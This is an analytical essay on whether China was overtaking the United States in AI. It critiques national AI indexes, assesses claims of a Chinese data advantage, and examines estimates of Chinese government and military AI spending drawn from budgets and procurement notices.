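The update is a poor guide to the trend, because Castro and McLaughlin had new data for only 15 of the old indicators and added one new indicator. They reused the 2019 scores for talent and adoption. China had narrowed the gap or extended its lead on more than half of the updated indicators, yet the overall American lead grew from 11.9 points to 12.6.

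Venture capital and private equity explain this. Chinese AI firms had raised 80 percent as much as American ones in 2017 and 2018, but only about 40 percent as much in 2019. That indicator was worth 5 points, and the drop widened the American lead by about 1.4 points. All the other changes combined, including those to the research indicators, moved about 0.7 points in China's favour. Castro and McLaughlin still expected China to close the gap eventually unless American policy changed. That forecast rests more on the number of improving indicators than on the total score.

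Castro and McLaughlin acknowledged that their weights were a matter of judgement. They gave data 25 points and hardware 10. Anyone who shared Buchanan's view of compute might have done the reverse, and swapping the two weights changes the 2021 result to 49 for the United States and 28 for China. Equal weights for all six categories give 43 and 34. One of the heaviest items in the data category, worth 5 points, rewarded light regulation, and China came first in it. This weighting was consistent with Castro and McLaughlin's policy views, as they also urged Congress not to let any new privacy law limit data collection.

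Size also affects the scores. When the Center divided most of the indicators by the number of workers, the 2021 scores became 58.0 for the United States, 24.2 for the EU and 17.8 for China. The totals are a better guide to national power, since an army or a large company can draw on the whole country's resources, while the per-worker figures are a better guide to how advanced an economy is. None of the Center's or Ding's indicators measured how well Chinese or American AI systems performed tasks such as recognising a face or translating a sentence.

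### The AI abstraction problem

Ding came to think that the difficulty with overall scores began with the term AI, which covers so many different things that a statement about who leads in it has no clear meaning. He called this the "AI abstraction problem" in his 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and proposed dividing the question by research inputs and outputs, by layer of the industry (from chips up to finished applications) and by subfield. He concluded that the United States still had the advantage in the quality of inputs and outputs, in the fundamental layers and in key subfields.

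The scorecards' figures are more informative when sorted this way. Researchers and research money are inputs and papers are an output, so an index that adds them together counts some of the same strength twice. Such an index also hides differences in quality. In the Center's 2021 data, for example, China published the most AI papers of the three but had the lowest citation rate.

China's total of 32 combines very different scores for different layers of the industry. China took more than three-quarters of the points for adoption, the top layer, but less than a quarter of those for hardware, the bottom layer. Ding's 2018 index was similarly split, with China ahead in data and in 2017 start-up funding, a proxy within the commercial sector, but behind on every other proxy.

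The leader also varied by subfield. Castro and colleagues reported that Microsoft or IBM had filed the most patent applications in 8 of 15 branches of machine learning, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences had filed the most in deep learning. Deep learning was behind most of the recent progress, so simply counting branches can mislead. However, the number of applications doesn't show whether the inventions were any good. Comparing subfields separately still requires judgement, but it lets readers see where that judgement comes in.

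The scorecards are decent evidence against the claim that China had already passed the United States overall, since the United States stays ahead under every set of weights tried above. The scorecards are much weaker evidence about whether or when China would catch up. A country's total score can stay the same while the components that will matter most are changing quickly, and nobody knew in 2019 which components those were.

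### Has the method improved?

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is one of the most developed recent indexes. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover 2024 and trimmed its list of indicators. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes the previous version, which had 42 indicators in eight groups. One was the number of notable machine-learning models each country had produced, which is a closer measure of capability than a count of phones. Four senior members of the team each proposed weights, and the team used the median. Readers who disagree can adjust each weight with a slider and see how the ranking changes, an improvement on 2018, when they had to recalculate the scores themselves.

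Some of the old problems remain in the 2024 version. Its education indicators counted only AI courses taught in English, and five other indicators used data from LinkedIn, an American site whose members are unlikely to be a fair sample of Chinese workers. The team filled missing values with the median across countries, which could badly understate a country as large as China on any measure of absolute size. They also gave less weight to groups of indicators with poor data, even where they thought the subject important, so the weights partly reflect how easy the data were to collect.

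Other index makers do more to test their results. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares countries on the responsible development and use of AI, recalculated its rankings by several methods. Changing the scale had little effect, changing the weights had a large effect, and using a geometric mean, which pulls down a country's overall score if any one of its scores is very low, had the largest.

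Recent indexes agree on the order of the two countries but not on the distance between them:

- For Stanford's 2025 release, LatestLY, an Indian news site, reported scores of 78.6 for the United States and 36.95 for China.
- Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, scored the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4.
- A Chinese state institute's 2026 index, covered by Liu (刘, 2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, has 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China. The gap had narrowed from 22 points in 2023 to 18 in 2025.

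China's score is 47 percent of the US score in the first index, 87 percent in the second and 77 percent in the third. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each index has its own scale. On Stanford's, for example, a zero on an indicator means only that a country came last among those compared. But most people who see the scores in a headline will assume they measure the same thing.

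The United States led China by 8.7 points in Li and Yin's index, but 3.6 of those points came from policy and governance, which they assessed partly by counting policy documents. A lead in that category is very weak evidence of better technology.

The gap looks smaller when the models themselves are compared. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from the same institute as the Vibrancy Tool, gives Arena ratings of 1,503 for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. A country can therefore have less than half its rival's score for AI activity and still build a chatbot that most users would struggle to distinguish from its rival's.

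## Did China's data give it an advantage?

Data was the only one of Ding's four drivers in which China led, and the Center for Data Innovation gave data a quarter of its total points. In 2021, Robert Work also named data as one of three areas in which China led. If the advantage was smaller than these analysts thought, much of the case that China would overtake the United States was weaker.

### "The new Saudi Arabia"

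Kai-Fu Lee popularised the best-known version of the claim that China's data gave it an advantage in AI. In September 2018 he told the China Development Forum that if data were the petroleum of the AI era, China would be Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). He added that China's mobile-payment, meal-delivery and bike-sharing businesses had dozens of times as much data as their American counterparts.

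The argument that China had a data advantage rests on more than population. Chinese people used their phones to pay for lunch, unlock a bicycle and book a doctor, so companies could record what they did offline as well as online. Police and city cameras added street footage. Lee said in McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence* that most users would trade some privacy for convenience, and that the government preferred to release new technology first and correct problems later. Companies that launched early would also start collecting data sooner.

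Lee qualified his slogan in the same interview. He expected China to lead in "perception AI", which uses cameras and sensors. He put the United States ahead in internet AI, with Chinese companies catching up, and rated robots and self-driving vehicles as 50-50. He gave the United States a substantial lead in business AI, probably for five years or longer, because Chinese data in most fields were not yet fully digitised and organised. He thought healthcare might be an exception, since Chinese companies could get data more easily there.

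Axios made a less careful version of the argument, describing China's data as an enormous asset because the total was growing 3 percent faster than the global average. The same article put global data growth at fivefold between 2018 and 2025, or about 26 percent a year. Even if China's data grew by 29 percent a year, its share of the world total would rise by less than a fifth over the period.

In 2021, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser under President Trump, and David Feith, a former State Department official, wrote that Beijing was "already beating" the United States in data. Their article, *The Most Powerful Data Broker in the World Is Winning the War*, which CNAS also published, argued that China was closing off its own data while absorbing other countries' by legal and illegal means. Such collection could be a serious problem for American privacy and counter-intelligence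 even if the data did little for Chinese AI.

### Sheehan's five dimensions

In July 2019 Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Chicago think tank MacroPolo, divided the question into five parts. In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) he compared data to labour, where workers' skills and mobility matter as well as their number. The South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* gives his verdict on each part.

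| Dimension | What it means | Leader | Sheehan's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many people supply data | Tie | Chinese companies have the largest home market, American companies have users worldwide |
| Depth | How much of each person's behaviour the data cover | China | Phones record payments, trips, meals and appointments |
| Quality | How accurate and well organised the data are | United States | Records are more reliable, and more of them are digital |
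| Diversity | How wide a range of people the data cover | United States | A mixed population at home and users in many countries |
| Access | Who can obtain data from public spaces | China | Police and city governments share camera data with companies |

The tie on quantity is the most surprising result. WeChat, China's main messaging app, had 1.1 billion users, almost all of them Chinese, while Facebook had 2.3 billion around the world. Sheehan concluded that Chinese companies could grow faster at home but that American ones could eventually grow larger. Ding's index measured data by the number of mobile phone users in each country, which leaves out people abroad whose data go to American companies. Splitting the index's points for data equally between the two countries would lower China's overall score from 53 to 45 percent of the American score.

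Sheehan and Lee largely agreed on data quality. Sheehan gave the example of software that predicts severe smog from past pollution readings. If those readings are false, the software learns false patterns. He thought inaccurate data were common in both public and private Chinese datasets.

Sheehan's verdict on diversity is more doubtful. He wrote that a system trained on a billion Chinese faces might struggle in Ethiopia or Norway. Five months later NIST, the US government's standards institute, published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers. It measured how often each algorithm wrongly matched photographs of two different people. These false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, and American algorithms had high error rates for both groups. Algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and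 white faces, and according to NIST's full report, some Chinese ones produced more false matches for white faces than for Asian faces.

NIST did not test the cause, but its scientists suggested that training data might be partly responsible. If so, the results support Sheehan's view that the mix of faces matters, but not his assumption that American developers had the better mix. Facebook and Google had users of every ethnicity, yet American algorithms performed as if trained mostly on white faces.

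Sheehan called his assessment a "relatively subjective" snapshot and asked readers to suggest ways of measuring each dimension. He put each country ahead on two dimensions and called the fifth a tie, but that tally isn't an overall score, because the country with the advantage can change with the product. A shopping app needs depth, for example, while a translation service needs diversity.

### Data for which task?

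CSET's *Messier than Oil* (2020) made this point about the armed forces. It argued that comparing two countries' total data is an oversimplification, because a developer can only use data prepared for a particular application. The data must be stored digitally, cleaned, converted to a consistent form, labeled and adapted for training. The paper called the point at which this work is complete the experimentation phase, and suggested that the first country to reach it for a given application would have the advantage there.

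A typical defence analyst spends as much as 80 percent of their time finding, obtaining and cleaning data, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also rejected the comparison with oil. War on the Rocks quotes him as saying that he treated data as "mineral ore".

Suppose a Chinese company has 30 million photographs of faces, each with a name from a police database. It can train software to recognise that two pictures show the same person despite differences in light, angle or age. The army then asks the company to find camouflaged vehicles in drone pictures taken from a great height. A vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels, and smoke or netting may hide part of it. The names are useless as labels for these pictures, so specialists must label each vehicle by type. There may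 be almost no pictures of an enemy's newest equipment in combat. The company's engineers and computers are still useful, and the software's ability to detect edges and textures may be reusable, but the 30 million faces contribute very little.

For this reason, CSET concluded that Chinese commercial data were unlikely to give China an advantage in military operations. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of its findings, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn little from civilian traffic about ground damaged by shelling. Another article in War on the Rocks points out that Chinese datasets also contain little about conditions abroad, where China's forces might have to fight.

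Intelligence work is a partial exception because its tasks can be much closer to commercial ones. CSET's *How to Tackle the Data Collection Behind China's AI Ambitions* describes how China might combine stolen American personnel files, location records and face recognition to identify members of the US armed forces. The personnel files would come from the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, so the size of China's population would not matter here either.

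Jason Matheny, CSET's director, sat on the NSCAI, which judged in 2021 that China was ahead in data. CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China* records his own view that data are not "a general-purpose resource". He also co-wrote a report that called China's advantage in access to data greatly exaggerated.

### Face recognition and police cameras

The claim was strongest in face recognition, where Chinese police had large amounts of the data that companies needed. A Chinese police force could give a contractor footage from a whole city, whereas businesses ran most of the cameras in the United States. The two countries had similar numbers of cameras per person, though. The research firm IHS Markit counted 349 million security cameras in China in 2018 and 70 million in the United States, which CBS News reported as one for every 4.1 people and one for every 4.6.

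Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether this access helped in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022). They identified 7,837 Chinese companies working on face recognition and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One police department in Heilongjiang, for example, hired a company to supply a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million face images.

The economists couldn't see how much footage each company received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per person in the area. They called a contract data-rich if that number was above the median and data-scarce if it was below. They compared the companies' software releases before and after their first police contract. All the companies in this comparison had won police work, so the general benefits of a government contract, such as money or reputation, should largely cancel out.

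After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20 percent over their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government use. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for differences such as a company's age, funding and previous output.

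This is good evidence that state data helped Chinese companies, but the effect was moderate. Companies with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by an estimated 5.8 products, so the extra data account for only about a quarter of the growth among companies with data-rich contracts. Product counts don't measure accuracy, and a comparison within China can't show how much the data helped these companies against American ones.

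The NIST rankings compare accuracy across countries, and Chinese developers did very well in them. Allison and Schmidt cited the five leading entries of November 2018 as evidence of Chinese strength. TechNode's *全球权威人脸识别竞赛成绩公布* (2018) lists these entries, which came from three developers because Yitu and SenseTime had two each. But success did not require a huge population. In the June ranking, covered in Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*, two Russian companies came third and fourth, although Russia has about a tenth of China's population. The Chinese company Megvii was still tied for first place in March 2024, but ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024) also puts companies from the Middle East near the top.

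The idea that China had weak privacy limits became less accurate in 2021, when it passed a Data Security Law and a Personal Information Protection Law. These laws firmly restricted how private companies could collect, use and transfer data, while the state kept broad control for itself. In 2019, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America had told the South China Morning Post that the "myth" of a Chinese data advantage was strengthening arguments against privacy regulation in the United States. The Center for Data Innovation's advice to Congress on privacy law is an example of such an argument.

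### Language models and public text

Sheehan had warned that user data would lose value if AI systems learned to generate their own training examples, as some game-playing programs already did. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead reduced its value because almost any developer could collect most of the data they needed, even though they needed far more than most earlier systems.

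A language model learns by predicting the next word in a passage. The passage already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and developers could train on huge quantities of text from websites, books and computer code. Records of bicycle trips and lunch payments were of little use for this. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022, did not own a search engine, a payment app or a social network. Its success is hard to reconcile with Lee's view that the company with the most user data would build the best product.

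China's large population didn't give it a large share of this text either. In the early 2020s about 60 percent of websites used English and 1.5 percent used Chinese. This gave the United States only a limited advantage, because Chinese developers could train on English websites too.

*The People's Republic of Data*, an August 2026 staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes public text as a commodity that gives little competitive advantage, because the leading developers have already used most of the open web. This is convincing for raw text, but developers may still gain an advantage by selecting and cleaning it better, as CSET's argument about preparation would suggest.

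Some people still think text data could give China an advantage. *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026) describes a national effort to expand Chinese-language data, a field that seems "more winnable" while the United States restricts other technology. Better Chinese text should help models serve Chinese users, but it is less likely to help with mathematics or programming, where much of the useful material is in English or in code.

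### Does industrial data change the answer?

The Commission's staff thought China might have a better chance with data that nobody can copy from the internet, such as factory records, private databases and readings from machines. China has an enormous manufacturing industry and many robots already at work, each able to record what it does. State-funded centres in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere employ people to demonstrate movements to humanoid robots. Jiang (2026) reported in *The world faces an AI data crunch* that the government's effort to increase the supply of data also supports its "AI Plus" policy of putting AI into industry.

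*China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (Zhu [朱], 2026) reports official totals of about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" and more than 1,565 petabytes of data by the end of June 2026. The volume had roughly tripled in nine months, from just over 500 petabytes in September 2025. But this is again a measure of volume, and an hour of high-definition video can take up as much space as a thousand books. The "AI-Ready" standard of China's National Data Administration is a more useful test, under which a dataset must need little further preparation and measurably improve a model. The published totals do not show how many of the datasets meet that standard.

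Getting data to the developers who need it is also difficult. China has set up official exchanges where companies can buy and sell data, but the Commission's staff found that many of the datasets were of poor quality or duplicated others. The largest exchanges each handled at most a few billion yuan a year, in a national data market worth more than 200 billion yuan. Big technology companies preferred to keep their best data to themselves. As of 2023, 85 percent of the data on open government platforms was incomplete.

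Chinese regulators also doubt the value of some of these data. In June 2026 they stopped approving new data-backed securities, partly because local governments were using them to get around borrowing limits. People in the industry said the underlying data were unlikely to earn much.

The argument that factory data gave China an advantage is more plausible than the older one based on population, because a robot's record of handling car parts is close to the task the next robot has to learn. But the Commission's staff did not compare Chinese robots with American ones or measure how much the extra data helped. The claim needs a measurement like the one Beraja and colleagues made for police footage.

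## How much were the Chinese state and military spending on AI?

Many Americans believed that the Chinese government was spending far more on AI than the US government, and the figure they quoted most often was $70 billion a year. The most detailed estimate of the Chinese government's spending on AI research in 2018 is a few billion dollars, about as much as the US government planned to spend in 2020. Later studies of military spending gave less support to those who thought the threat was exaggerated, because China's military was probably spending about as much on AI as the Pentagon.

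### The $70 billion figure

At an Air Force Association breakfast on 26 July 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, who headed intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance for the US Air Force, estimated "total spending on artificial intelligence systems in China" at $12 billion in 2017 and expected it to reach at least $70 billion by 2020 (Pawlyk 2018, *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*). That implies growth of 80 percent a year. Jamieson did not explain how she reached either figure, and more than a year later Acharya and Arnold noted that her method was still not public.

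She didn't say that the government was spending the money or that it was for research, and nobody can check her estimate because she didn't define what it covered. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays is also spending money on an AI system. Under a broad enough definition she might have been right, since the 2017 plan's output targets for AI and related industries in 2020 came to well over $70 billion.

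Jamieson told her audience to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending", and others made that comparison. Pawlyk wrote that the Pentagon was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI, but the same article cites figures from the research firm Govini that work out at about $2.4 billion. The Next Web (2018) put American spending at "a couple billion". A year later an opinion article in The Hill, which Acharya and Arnold quote, contrasted the $70 billion forecast for China with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020. The article compared a forecast that may have covered every buyer in China with the research budget of one American department, which left out spending by companies such as Google and Amazon.

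Gregory Allen made a clearer claim in a February 2019 report for CNAS. He acknowledged that China did not publish a total for government AI spending, but wrote that the total was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". His evidence was that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion). Because his claim was about government money, other researchers could test it against the Chinese budget.

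### Working from the budget

Acharya and Arnold started with the Chinese Ministry of Finance's accounts for 2018. The central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) on science and technology. The ministry listed 436.7 billion yuan of this ($63.3 billion) as basic research, applied research or experimental development, which turns research results into working technology. The accounts had no separate line for AI, so Acharya and Arnold picked a public programme to represent each kind of research, estimated the share of its money that went to AI, and applied that share to the whole category.

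The estimate for basic research used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. A keyword search of its 2018 grants found 1,268 related to AI, worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the total. The foundation's own categories put the share of its main grant programme at a similar level, with 1.2 percent for AI alone and 3.2 percent for AI and automation together.

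For applied research and experimental development, Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs, in which the government invites bids for projects it has specified. They read 40 calls for bids, which described 594 projects. Under a strict standard, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or a particular AI method, 22 projects qualified, with about 3 percent of the money. Under a generous standard, which also counted anything "smart", autonomous or robotic, 85 qualified, with about 13 percent. They lowered the upper figure to 10 percent because many of the extra projects probably spent heavily on hardware for robots, factories and infrastructure, and little on AI itself.

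China does not publish its defence research budget, but the ministry's total for science and technology was 308.8 billion yuan larger than the sum of its listed items. Following earlier scholars, Acharya and Arnold presumed that some of the difference was military. To get an upper limit, they treated all of it as military and counted 60 percent as research and development, or about 185 billion yuan. They had no evidence of how much went to AI, so they assumed a share similar to the civilian one.

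| Type of research | Total in 2018 (billion yuan) | AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) | In dollars | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | $0.09–0.29 billion | Low to moderate |
| Applied and experimental | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Defence | Up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| **All** | | | **13.5–57.5** | **$2.0–8.4 billion** | Very low |

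Acharya and Arnold asked readers to treat these figures only as a rough order of magnitude. Applied and experimental work makes up about four-fifths of the lower total and two-thirds of the upper one, and the estimate for it is based on calls worth 13.6 billion yuan, less than 4 percent of the spending they were used to estimate. The calls date from October 2018 to August 2019, so most came out after the year in question. They gave no budgets for individual projects, and Acharya and Arnold had to assume that every project within a programme received the same amount and that each was either entirely about AI or not at all.

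Defence spending on AI could also have been below the lower figure, which takes 1 percent of the full 185 billion yuan even though Acharya and Arnold thought it highly unlikely that all of the unexplained money was military.

Errors like these could easily halve or double the total, but they are too small to support a figure in the tens of billions. Even $20 billion in government spending on AI research would have been almost a third of the $63.3 billion in listed research spending. Jamieson's $70 billion is larger than that entire budget. It would still be more than three-quarters of the budget after adding about $27 billion, the most that China could have spent on undisclosed defence research.

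Jamieson's forecast of $70 billion for AI in 2020 cannot have been a measure of public research spending, even allowing for growth. The listed research budget rose by about 10 percent between 2017 and 2018. Two more years at that pace would have brought it to about $77 billion, and spending $70 billion on AI would have left a tenth of it for medicine, physics, agriculture and all other fields.

The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* reports that the US administration's request for fiscal year 2020 included nearly $1 billion for AI research outside defence. Adding the Pentagon's planned $4 billion brings the American total to about $5 billion, near the middle of the Chinese range. The years differ, and market exchange rates understate what money buys in China, where wages are lower. But these figures are very hard to reconcile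 with a gap of ten or twenty to one.

MIT Technology Review also inferred from the study that the United States might be outspending China on military AI, because most of China's AI money seemed to be going to civilian research and most of America's to defence. That inference relied on the defence row of the table, in which Acharya and Arnold had very little confidence.

### Announced, raised and spent

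Allen's evidence for spending in the tens of billions of dollars was that Shanghai and Tianjin had each announced a 100 billion yuan AI fund in 2018. Both were guidance funds, which combine a little public money with a larger amount from other investors. The announced figure is therefore a target for the total from the government and other investors. Most such funds expect to invest the money over a period of up to ten years.

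Funds often miss these targets. Acharya and Arnold found that Shanghai's AI fund had opened in August 2019 with a tenth of its target. Some targets were unrealistic. One fund in Hubei province had a target of 1 trillion yuan, almost a third of the province's annual GDP.

To estimate how much of this money reached AI companies, Acharya and Arnold began with 48 funds that appeared to focus on AI or other strategic and emerging technologies.

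| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Targets of the 48 funds | $628 billion |
| Raised by late 2018 | At most a third, as for guidance funds generally | $209 billion |
| Invested during 2018 | A fifth of the money raised, the recent pace of China's national chip investment fund | $40 billion |
| Invested in AI | 5–20 percent | $2–8 billion |

They chose generous assumptions, since the chip fund invested unusually fast and the assumed share for AI was about twice what they had found in the research programmes. They suspected that the real figure was below $8 billion. Even $8 billion is only about an eightieth of the amount announced.

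A second team, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, checked the result by looking at all venture capital going into Chinese AI companies (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*). Investors put about $20 billion into AI start-ups worldwide in 2018, and Chinese companies received 29 percent of this, or roughly $6 billion. That sum includes investments by guidance funds, so those investments cannot have exceeded it, provided the commercial databases recorded most of the deals.

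Even the money that guidance funds do invest isn't research spending, because it buys shares in companies that can use it for salaries, advertising or office rent. Acharya and Arnold also doubted that the funds chose their investments well. To attract private investors, the state often gives up part of its profits and takes on most of the losses. Managers still have good reason to avoid risky start-ups, since a failure could hurt them and a success would not make them rich. Much of the money went to large, established companies or to projects such as industrial parks.

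If guidance funds count as Chinese AI spending, American venture capital should count too, and Acharya and Arnold expected that comparison to favour the United States. But leaving the funds out altogether would also be a mistake, because China was trying to invest far more through them than other governments had through similar schemes. Adding the upper estimate for the funds to the upper estimate for research gives a generous total of about $16 billion in state support for 2018, which is still short of "tens of billions".

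### A stricter count

Colvin and colleagues had looked only for Chinese figures that could fairly be compared with US federal spending on non-defence AI research. They counted money if it came from the central government, funded AI research and was likely to be spent. They also adopted the US government's definition of AI, which excludes projects that fit better under another heading, such as robotics or large-scale data management.

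They found $138 million for 2018. The table compares their results with Acharya and Arnold's figures for the same programmes.

| Programme | Acharya and Arnold | Colvin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | 1.1–3.2% for AI | 1.0% for AI |
| National Key R&D Programs | 3–13% for AI | 0.7% for AI |
| AI "megaproject", a national programme (2018 call for projects) | $131 million, the whole budget | $82 million |

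The widest gap is in the National Key R&D Programs, and it comes mainly from how AI is defined. Colvin and colleagues found 61 projects there with keywords related to AI. After reading the descriptions, they judged that many had little or nothing to do with AI and that only 11 were mainly about it by the American standard. They called their total a lower bound, because projects in robotics and other neighbouring fields can include some AI research.

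If Acharya and Arnold had used 0.7 percent in their calculation, their estimate for applied and experimental work would have fallen from at least $1.6 billion to about $0.4 billion. Colvin and colleagues would not extrapolate from their own results in this way. The science foundation and the Key Programs, which were among the most transparent programmes, together paid for only about a tenth of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on non-defence research in 2018. Both teams had also picked programmes known to fund AI, which could overstate the AI share. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could produce a national total reliable enough to compare with the American one.

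This is a serious objection to the estimate of "a few billion dollars", but it lends much less support to the higher claims. For the total to reach $20 billion, more than a third of the other nine-tenths of the budget would have had to go to AI. Neither team found an AI share above 13 percent in the two large programmes they could examine.

The American total also depends on the definition of AI spending. The US budget for fiscal year 2020 included $654 million for projects classed mainly as AI and another $319 million for AI work under other headings. Comparing a strict American count with a loose Chinese one could make China look well ahead, even if both figures were accurate.

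### What the Chinese military bought

Acharya and Arnold had inferred military spending from a gap in the accounts. Two years later, their CSET colleagues Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy found more direct evidence in contracts. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), they collected 66,207 procurement notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies published between the end of March and the beginning of December 2020. These included 18,354 public awards of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to combat drones.

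A search for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", produced 523 contracts. The researchers removed 180 that did not involve AI, such as contracts for military education, and kept 343, or 1.9 percent of the public awards. They applied that percentage to the whole equipment budget. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and equipment had taken about 41 percent of the budget in 2017, the last year with a detailed breakdown. That gives $86 billion for equipment and about $1.6 billion for AI.

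Fedasiuk and colleagues called $1.6 billion a floor for the PLA's AI spending, because the PLA probably keeps its largest AI projects secret and because equipment contracts leave out much of the research. They used Acharya and Arnold's upper limit for defence AI research, $2.7 billion, as a ceiling. Other analysts had estimated that the Pentagon spent $0.8–1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7–3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the two militaries probably spent similar amounts on AI.

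The floor and ceiling of the Chinese range are both less firm than those terms suggest. The floor uses AI's 1.9 percent share of the number of contracts, and the AI contracts were small, averaging $240,000. If the PLA's other purchases cost more on average, as ships and aircraft certainly do, AI's share of the money was below 1.9 percent. But defence companies, research institutes and other bodies awarded four-fifths of the contracts in the sample. Among the PLA's own service branches, about one equipment contract in twenty involved AI, and applying that share to the budget would give more than $4 billion. The ceiling measures research while the floor measures purchases, so an estimate of the military's total spending on AI would have to include both.

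The comparison with the Pentagon also depends on what counts as AI. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles, most of them drones, made up 35 percent of the Chinese contracts. If they made up the same share of spending, excluding them lowers the $1.6 billion Chinese figure to about $1 billion, which is within the American range for AI alone. If they are included, and unmanned and autonomous systems are added to the American figure, the Pentagon is ahead with $2.5–4.8 billion. Because these estimates are rough, "on a par" is a fair summary.

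Rough parity is still important evidence against the more relaxed view of China. The PLA was spending about as much on AI as the American forces were, from a smaller official budget, so it probably gave AI a higher priority. The estimates are too rough to confirm or rule out MIT Technology Review's suggestion that the United States might be outspending China on military AI.

Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 AI suppliers to the PLA in the contracts. Of these, 61 percent were private companies, most of them founded since 2010. Only 22 suppliers, or 8 percent, faced specific restrictions from the US Departments of Commerce, Treasury or Defense. The South China Morning Post reversed this finding, reporting that just 22 were *not* under Commerce Department restrictions, which would mean that American restrictions already covered nearly all of the PLA's known AI suppliers. CSET's own summary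 confirms the 8 percent figure.

### Contracts and requests from 2023 and 2024

CSET later repeated the exercise with more documents. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that listed a price added up to $535.5 million over the two years, an average of about $256,000 each. If the other contracts were similar in size, the total would be roughly $370 million a year.

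That is less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion estimated for 2020. The later figure covers only public contracts, and some notices from early 2023 are missing, so the two figures do not conflict. But the difference shows that much of the earlier estimate came from assuming that the PLA's secret purchases resemble its public ones.

Public buying was growing moderately. The number of notices from May to December rose by 20 percent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, and their value rose by 12.5 percent. McFaul and colleagues give the increase in number as 16 percent, apparently by mistake.

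*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, February 2026), by members of the same group, covers an earlier stage of procurement, when the PLA invites companies to bid. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from 2023 and 2024, then read a large share of those concerning command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They used a broad definition of AI that included data collection and virtual reality, and they did not estimate total spending.

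Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues took this as a sign that the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply and did not expect all of them to work. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for ways to find American ships and submarines, to counter American satellites, or to make and detect deepfakes. Many were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA may want partly because it does not fully trust its officers' judgement.

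Some of the rules hindered experimentation. Many requests were open only to bidders that had been in business for at least three years, which shut out the newest companies.

Probasco and colleagues argued that the American lead in the most advanced AI models does not guarantee that the US military will put AI to use faster than the PLA. The warning is reasonable, and cheap trials could matter more than one would guess from their budgets if the PLA adopts the ones that succeed. But the requests show only what the PLA wanted to buy, and Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well the resulting systems performed or whether any units were using them.

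## Did China have the researchers?

As with spending, analysts disagreed about China's supply of AI researchers largely because they counted different things. Their counts from 2017 to 2019 all put the United States ahead, with anywhere from two to twenty-two experts for each one in China. By 2025 China had moved ahead on one of the better measures, the number of researchers with papers at a leading conference who worked in each country's organisations.

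### Who counts as an AI expert?

According to the white paper *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), by Tencent Research Institute and the recruitment site BOSS Zhipin, about 300,000 people worldwide worked in AI or studied it at university. It gives 78,700 for the United States and 39,200 for China, but these figures cover employees of AI start-ups, including any accountants and sales staff. They exclude universities and large companies such as Google and Baidu.

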